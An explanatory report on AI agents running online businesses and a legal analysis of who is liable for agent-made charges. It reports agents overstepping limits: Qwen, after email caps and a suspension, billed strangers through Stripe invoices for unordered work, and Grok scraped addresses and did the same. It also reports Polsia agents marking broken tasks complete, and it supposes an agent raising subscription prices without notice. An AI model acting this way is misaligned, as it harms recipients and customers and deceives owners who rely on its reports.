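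Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service called Codeprobe that checked software for problems. When Qwen reached its email limit, it bought a subscription to a mailing service and sent another 113 messages. The mailing service suspended its account, so Qwen used Stripe to issue 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work the recipients hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and canceled the invoices.

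Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, collected email addresses from a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to promote a service called Applyboost. It too went from sending emails to sending Stripe invoices, which totaled $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped it after recipients complained publicly.

Other accounts of the test differ from etailment's on some figures. AI Daily Digest attributes $12,431 in fake invoices to Qwen alone, but that is the total for Qwen and Grok combined. Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026) puts the number of addresses taken from Hacker News at about 780, more than twice etailment's 373.

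These invoices are the clearest documented case of wrongful billing by agents with access to a payment processor. The recipients had no cards saved with Codeprobe or Applyboost, so Stripe couldn't charge them automatically and could collect only if they chose to pay. Evidently none did, but busy bookkeepers sometimes pay bills without checking them. Qwen's invoices averaged $247, and a single payment would have made Qwen the highest earner of the seven.

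Stripe's approval rules wouldn't have stopped Qwen, but a restricted key without Write permission for invoices would have. Both agents turned to invoices after running into limits on email, and Stripe can email an invoice to anyone the seller names. An owner who restricts an agent's email account should also check which of its other tools can send messages.

Build Fast with AI calls the invoices a failure of specification, because nobody had told the agents not to bill strangers, an instruction no person would need. The instructions did not forbid this, but all seven agents had the same ones, and etailment describes only two that sent invoices. A GPT-5.6 model spent $58 on advertising and got 48 visitors, one of whom started a $19 order but never paid. Meta's Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views through a free trial and then did nothing for more than 50 hours. Bottleneck Labs attributes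 the misconduct to the models and considers all seven unfit to run a business alone.

Build Fast with AI also points out that 72 hours is a short time and that writing to strangers is a hard way to win a first customer. The lack of sales is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would sell for an established shop. These conditions are less of an excuse for the invoices, because an established shop also has bad weeks.

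### A checkout that took payments and lost the orders

Customers can also lose money when an agent charges the right amount. An agent called Laila built Payhook, a checkout service for digital products, while Laila's owner, who signs as kdawg, reviewed and merged the code. kdawg's *I gave an AI agent a business to run* (2026) describes a serious bug.

When a customer pays, Stripe sends a message called a webhook to the shop's server, which then records the sale. Laila had given Stripe the address `getpayhook.com`, but the site's host redirected that address to `www.getpayhook.com`. Unlike a browser, Stripe doesn't follow redirects, so none of the purchases reached Payhook's database even though every payment succeeded.

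A buyer in that position would probably have paid and received no download link. Kdawg doesn't say whether any of the payments came from real customers. Laila found the cause by reading Stripe's delivery logs, corrected the address and had Stripe resend a message, which arrived.

No spending limit or approval rule would have caught this bug, because nothing was wrong with the payments. The recipe shop's owner could catch a similar one by buying the $12 booklet and checking that it arrives.

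These cases include no reported wrongful refunds or mistaken charges to saved cards, but the agents made so few sales that they had little to refund and few customers to charge again.

### Companies by subscription

Polsia charges $49 a month to run a customer's whole company. The customer supplies an idea, and Polsia's agents build the product, set prices, answer support requests and do the marketing. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Polsia* (2026), founder Ben Cera, who also goes by Ben Broca, estimated that AI does about 80% of the work. He leaves the customer to provide taste, positioning and an audience. Earendel's owner also supplied an audience, whereas Jarvis had none and made no sales.

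Polsia says it has grown quickly. Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026) reports that Polsia raised the $30 million in May at a valuation of $250 million. Cera said his AI found the investors and negotiated the terms, and he "just showed up for signatures".

Polsia sets up email addresses, servers, databases and Stripe accounts for its customers, so they don't have to connect their own, according to TeamDay's *Polsia*. According to Mentat's *Polsia*, the Stripe account can take real money. Neither source identifies the account holder, so it is unclear who passes Stripe's identity check and who owes money after a chargeback.

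Polsia could open an account in each customer's name through Stripe Connect. The customer would then have to complete the identity check and could end up on the card networks' list of terminated sellers because of what Polsia's agents did. Or Polsia could hold the accounts itself, in which case it would be liable to Stripe for chargebacks, and customers would depend on it to pass on their earnings. A customer should find out which arrangement applies before the first sale.

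Polsia also takes 20% of revenue, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*. For the recipe shop, with sales of $4,000 a month, that would be $800 on top of the $49 subscription. Stripe's card fees on the same sales would be $176.

Few of Polsia's companies are likely to sell that much. In its launch text on Product Hunt (*Polsia*), Polsia claimed more than 500 companies and $450,000 in annual recurring revenue. Subscriptions from 500 companies would account for about $294,000 of that. If the other $156,000 all came from Polsia's 20% share of sales, the companies would be selling an average of about $130 a month each, or less if some of it came from other fees.

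The complaints are mostly about what founders pay Polsia. SavvyMonk reports that Polsia is rated 2.1 out of 5 on the review site Trustpilot, where customers say its agents used up their credits on tasks that were marked complete but didn't work. The rating comes from only 25 reviews, which may not be representative of the 7,600 businesses Polsia claims. One user on Product Hunt found the service helpful for planning and market research but thought it struggled to turn an idea into a business. A customer also asked on Product Hunt about his company's data, because he couldn't tell where it was or how to reach it.

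An owner who can't see the data would struggle to notice that a customer had been overcharged. No overcharged customers appear in the published complaints, but shoppers who bought from one of these companies might not know Polsia was involved.

### No known case of an agent starting unasked

No published case shows an agent opening a payment processor account and charging the public without being asked. Nyx came closest to opening such an account, but it opened a marketplace account instead, its owner had told it to start a business, and nobody paid. Qwen billed people without being told to, but Bottleneck Labs had given it the Stripe account and told it to make money.

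The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no agent has applied to a payment processor with a stolen identity. Such an agent would look like a human fraudster, and the processor would probably record the attempt as an ordinary false application.

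## Legal analysis: who answers for a charge that an agent made

Suppose the recipe shop has grown to 400 subscribers at $20 a month. The owner has told the agent to increase profit but hasn't mentioned prices. On 1 March the agent moves everyone to a $30 plan without warning them, and Stripe collects $12,000 instead of $8,000.

The customers almost certainly didn't agree to the extra $10. Those who complain in time can usually get it back, and the account holder pays. It is less clear whether the account holder can recover the money from whoever built the agent. If nobody can find an account holder, customers may have no practical remedy.

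### Whether the customers agreed to $30

American law allowed software to make contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which also applies in New York.

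Section 14 of the model law covers automated transactions. In Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, as long as the person does something they are free to refuse, such as pressing "Subscribe", and has reason to know that this will complete the deal.

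Such a contract binds the account holder because the Act treats the program as the account holder's tool. The drafters gave the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low, where the order counts as an act of the business that runs the computer. They also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to treat those as electronic agents. So if the shop's agent offers a customer the $12 booklet for $9 and the customer accepts, the owner generally has to honor that price, even if the owner didn't know about the discount at the time.

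Section 14 doesn't help the shop collect $30, though. The 400 customers pressed "Subscribe" when the price was $20 and did nothing on 1 March. The agent changed a record at Stripe, which doesn't create an agreement with a customer. The strangers who received Qwen's 50 invoices also owed nothing, because they had never ordered the work.

The shop's best argument would come from its original terms. Many subscription contracts let the seller raise the price after giving notice, and a customer who stays after proper notice may have accepted the increase. Section 14 leaves that question to ordinary contract law. In this case the agent gave no notice, so the customers could not have accepted the increase by staying.

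Ordinary contract law can also release an owner from an agent's worst deals. A seller can often cancel a contract made by mistake if the buyer had reason to know about the mistake. Nobody who agreed to buy a Cybertruck for $1 from Andon Labs' agent could claim to have thought the price was right, but a customer who haggled a booklet down to $9 could.

### Consent to recurring charges in the United States

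Subscriptions depend on what regulators call a negative option, in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to the next charge. The main federal statute on online negative options is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces it. According to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), ROSCA gives the seller three duties:

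- Disclose all material terms clearly before taking the customer's billing details
- Get the customer's express informed consent before charging the account
- Provide a simple way to stop recurring charges

Even if the shop did all this when it sold the $20 subscription, the FTC could argue that nobody consented to a $30 charge. The owner might reply that the customers had agreed to a subscription whose price could change, but that reply is weak if the sign-up page mentioned only $20. The FTC could also rely on the general ban on unfair practices, since several courts have held that billing people without their express informed consent is unfair.

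The FTC's broad cancellation rule, often called "click to cancel", is not in force. The agency adopted it in October 2024, but a federal appeals court threw it out on 8 July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires. An older rule is still in force, but it covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to 25 sellers. The agency asked for comments on a new rule in March 2026, but ZwillGen expects an amended version to take years (*FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026).

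About 30 states have filled some of the gap with laws on automatic renewal or cancellation, according to Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), and New York City's rule took effect on 1 October 2026. California's law requires sellers to give subscribers 7 to 30 days' notice of a price increase, with instructions for cancelling. If the agent had emailed all 400 customers three weeks ahead with the new price and a cancellation link, the shop would be in a much stronger position.

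The FTC continues to bring cases under ROSCA. In May 2026, Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, agreed to pay $35 million over claims that it hid renewal terms and cancellation fees. It neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations, according to the National Law Review's *FTC’s Shutterstock Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of Auto-Renewal Practices* (2026). The FTC may also sue the people behind a company. In June it sued a group of subscription businesses and eight individuals (Mondaq's *FTC Continues Crackdown On Subscription Businesses* (2026)).

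A recipe shop is a much less likely target than Shutterstock, but the possible penalties are large. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) gives a maximum of $53,088 per violation of another FTC rule, and the same part of the FTC Act sets the penalties under ROSCA. If each of the 400 charges counted as a violation, the theoretical maximum would be about $21 million.

But to get civil penalties, the FTC must show that the seller knew the practice was unlawful, or that the circumstances made this plain. An owner who was asleep when the agent changed the price can credibly argue that neither was true. That argument is much weaker if the owner reads a complaint on 2 March and lets the shop charge $30 again in April. The FTC can ask a court to order refunds without proving either.

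### European rules on price changes and renewals

Some of the shop's customers may live in the European Union. Under EU law on unfair contract terms, a court can refuse to enforce a clause that lets the seller raise the price at will without giving customers a fair chance to cancel.

The EU's payment services directive (PSD2) is the source of the rules on strong customer authentication. Authentication at sign-up is good evidence that the cardholder set up the subscription, but it doesn't show that they agreed to pay €30.

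PSD2 also gives customers a refund right that fits this case well. Customers have eight weeks to ask their bank for the money back if the seller started the payment, the customer hadn't authorized an exact amount, and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. Someone who has paid €20 every month for a year could reasonably say they didn't expect a €30 charge. If the customer had authorized exactly €20 a month, the €30 payment may count as unauthorized, and the deadline is then 13 months.

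The EU may add more rules. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* lists trouble with canceling and renewing digital subscriptions among the problems the planned law should address. The European Commission presented its proposal on 11 November 2026. According to Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions* (2026), sellers would have to remind customers before a free trial turns into a paid plan, provide an easy way to cancel online, and send a reminder before renewing contracts of six months or longer. The draft treats shorter contracts, such as a monthly recipe plan, differently. Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to negotiate the text.

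### How customers get the money back

A customer who notices the extra $10 can ask the shop to refund it. If the shop refuses, or an agent replies without refunding the money, the customer can dispute the charge with their bank.

| Route | Usual deadline | Customer's complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card-network dispute | 120 days from the payment | The shop charged the wrong amount, or charged without permission |
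| US credit card, billing error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | The statement shows a wrong or unauthorized charge |
| US debit card, transfer error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | The transfer was incorrect or unauthorized |
| EU, payment started by the seller | 8 weeks from the payment | The amount was more than the customer could reasonably expect |
| EU, unauthorized payment | 13 months from the payment | The customer never authorized it |

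The US debit-card rules come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its regulations. When a regular payment changes in amount, the customer should receive written notice at least ten days in advance, which the agent did not send. After a complaint, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate, but it can take longer if it provisionally returns the money.

Customers may find it harder to show that a charge was unauthorized than that it was incorrect. Under the US debit rules, a transfer is unauthorized if somebody made it without the customer's authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The shop had permission to charge the card some amount, and the customer received the recipes. A customer who disputes the amount instead only has to show that the agreed price was $20.

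When a customer wins a card dispute, Stripe takes the money from the account owner and doesn't need to prove that the owner was careless. The owner accepted responsibility for disputes when opening the account, and Stripe's revised terms reportedly cover an agent's actions too.

The owner can limit the loss by refunding customers early. Refunding $10 to each of the 400 customers returns $4,000 that the shop shouldn't have collected and costs it $116 in extra card fees that Stripe keeps. If the owner waits and 40 customers successfully dispute the full $30, the shop loses $1,200 in payments and at least $600 in dispute fees, and it still owes $10 to each of the other 360.

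### Whether "the agent did it" is a defense

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after his grandmother died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

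The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt's claim was also about misleading information he had relied on, whereas the recipe shop's customers didn't rely on anything the agent told them in March. The reasoning still applies fairly easily to the shop, because the owner chose to run the agent in the shop's name.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame, so the law doesn't make the recipe shop's owner automatically liable.

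*FTC v. Neovi* (2010), which the FTC cites in its 2026 notice, supports the same conclusion. A company ran a website where people could create checks, and fraudsters used it to draw money from other people's accounts. The company blamed its users, but a federal appeals court held it liable because it had kept running a service that predictably led to unauthorized withdrawals. The FTC could make a similar argument against an owner who gives an agent permission to change every subscription, tells it to increase profit and never checks the prices.

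Owners can sometimes escape a deal because an employee had no authority to make it, but that argument applies poorly to an AI agent. Under the leading summary of American agency law, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, because only a person can be one. On that view the AI is equipment, and what it did in the shop's name matters much more to customers than the owner's private instructions to it.

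The owner's ignorance does matter when a claim depends on knowledge or intent, most clearly in fraud. A customer who alleged fraud would have to show that the owner knowingly or recklessly deceived people, and the agent's reasoning log might not prove the owner's state of mind.

### Passing the loss to the developer or processor

An owner who has refunded the customers may want to recover the money from the agent's supplier. Any claim would start with the contract. AI companies commonly disclaim responsibility for what their models produce and cap the damages they will pay. Under those terms, an owner who connected a general-purpose assistant to Stripe can recover little. An owner would have a better claim against a firm that sold them a finished selling agent and promised it would obey consumer law.

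Product liability probably won't cover money lost through an agent's charge. In the United States it mostly covers injuries and damaged property, and courts generally don't extend it to money lost in business. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but doesn't cover purely financial losses. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* describes it as an open question how courts will apply product liability, consumer protection and agency law to AI.

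Stripe is an even less promising target, because it carried out the request the agent sent with the owner's key. Regulators can act against a processor that keeps working for a seller despite clear signs of fraud. Crowell & Moring reports that the FTC and several states took action against one in autumn 2026. One unannounced price increase at a small shop wouldn't give Stripe that kind of warning.

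### The argument over whether existing law is enough

The argument for existing law is that whoever opened the account should pay when the agent overcharges people. That person or company passed an identity check, chose to use the agent, gave it a key, receives the income from it and can switch it off. If that party is responsible, courts don't need to decide what the agent intended. Proskauer's lawyers describe the legal basis for electronic transactions as well established, and AB 316 strengthens that position in California.

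Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) argue in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* that liability rules assume human intent and direct causation, and that both become unclear when an agent makes its own decisions. They say liability may depend on whether the agent stayed within its authority, and on whether the harm came from its own conduct or from its instructions. They wrote the analysis for the International Monetary Fund in April, but the views are their own and not necessarily the IMF's.

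Davidovic and Tourpe also identify what they call an instruction gap. Payment law generally looks for an instruction from the account holder for each payment. With an agent, the account holder gives a broad mandate and the agent decides on the payments later. Authorization becomes "structural and mandate-based", in a phrase quoted by Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026). This makes it harder to trace a disputed payment back to anyone's consent. Davidovic and Tourpe expect account holders, payment firms and payment systems to bear the cost.

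Their analysis is mainly about agents that pay. Existing law is clear enough about the 400 overcharged customers, because each is a person who agreed to pay $20 and the shop has a known owner. The owner, not the customers, is responsible for the owner's vague instructions. The remaining problem is enforcement. If only 40 people complain and the shop refunds only them, it keeps $3,600 that it owes to the others, and few people would go to court over $10.

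The answer changes if customers use agents too. Suppose 100 of the subscribers have meal-planning agents that manage their subscriptions. In February, the shop's agent offers those agents a renewal at $30, and they accept without telling anyone. Under section 14, two programs can make that contract.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives these customers little help in getting out of the charge. It sometimes lets a person cancel after making a mistake while dealing with a seller's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. This right covers only mistakes made by individuals, so a customer whose agent misread $30 as $20 would have to rely on the general law of mistake. ROSCA might be more useful because it requires the consumer's express informed consent, but it is unclear whether a program can give that consent for someone who never saw the price.

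Banks would have trouble with the same complaint. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, existing rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorized use from a user's own negligence when an agent hallucinates and sends money to the wrong place. Stripe tells businesses that in many jurisdictions it is hard to determine who is responsible for an agent's bad purchase. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) devoted a session to whether current law can accommodate payments started by agents or has structural gaps.

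So the IMF analysis is more convincing than the defense of existing law when an agent consents on the customer's behalf, but less convincing when an agent only sets the seller's price.

### When nobody can find the account holder

Suppose someone opened a shop's Stripe account with a stolen identity, set an agent running and disappeared with the payouts. The person whose name is on the account knew nothing about it and shouldn't have to pay.

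If the seller has disappeared, customers who paid by card can still dispute the charges. Existing law and card rules protect them by making a solvent company, either Stripe or the acquirer, absorb whatever it can't collect from the seller.

An agent that takes stablecoins in its own wallet has no such company behind it. It could collect $20 from each of the 400 customers, $8,000 in all, and never send a recipe, though it couldn't raise the price to $30 without the buyers' signatures.

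In principle, whoever set the agent running would be liable, and AB 316 would prevent that person from blaming the agent. Customers would first have to find the person, perhaps through the company that rents out the server. Circle can freeze USDC in a particular wallet, but it generally acts on legal orders, and the agent might already have spent the tokens. Hardly any customers would pursue either option over a $20 loss.

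Davidovic and Tourpe discuss a possible remedy called "know your agent", which would give each financial agent a verifiable identity tied to a legal entity. If wallets and facilitators refused to deal with unregistered agents, buyers could at least find out whom to sue. But a dishonest operator could register with a stolen identity, or sell only to buyers whose software doesn't check registration. Registration also wouldn't refund anyone. For that, some company would have to hold the money for a while or promise to cover the loss, as processors and acquirers do for card payments.
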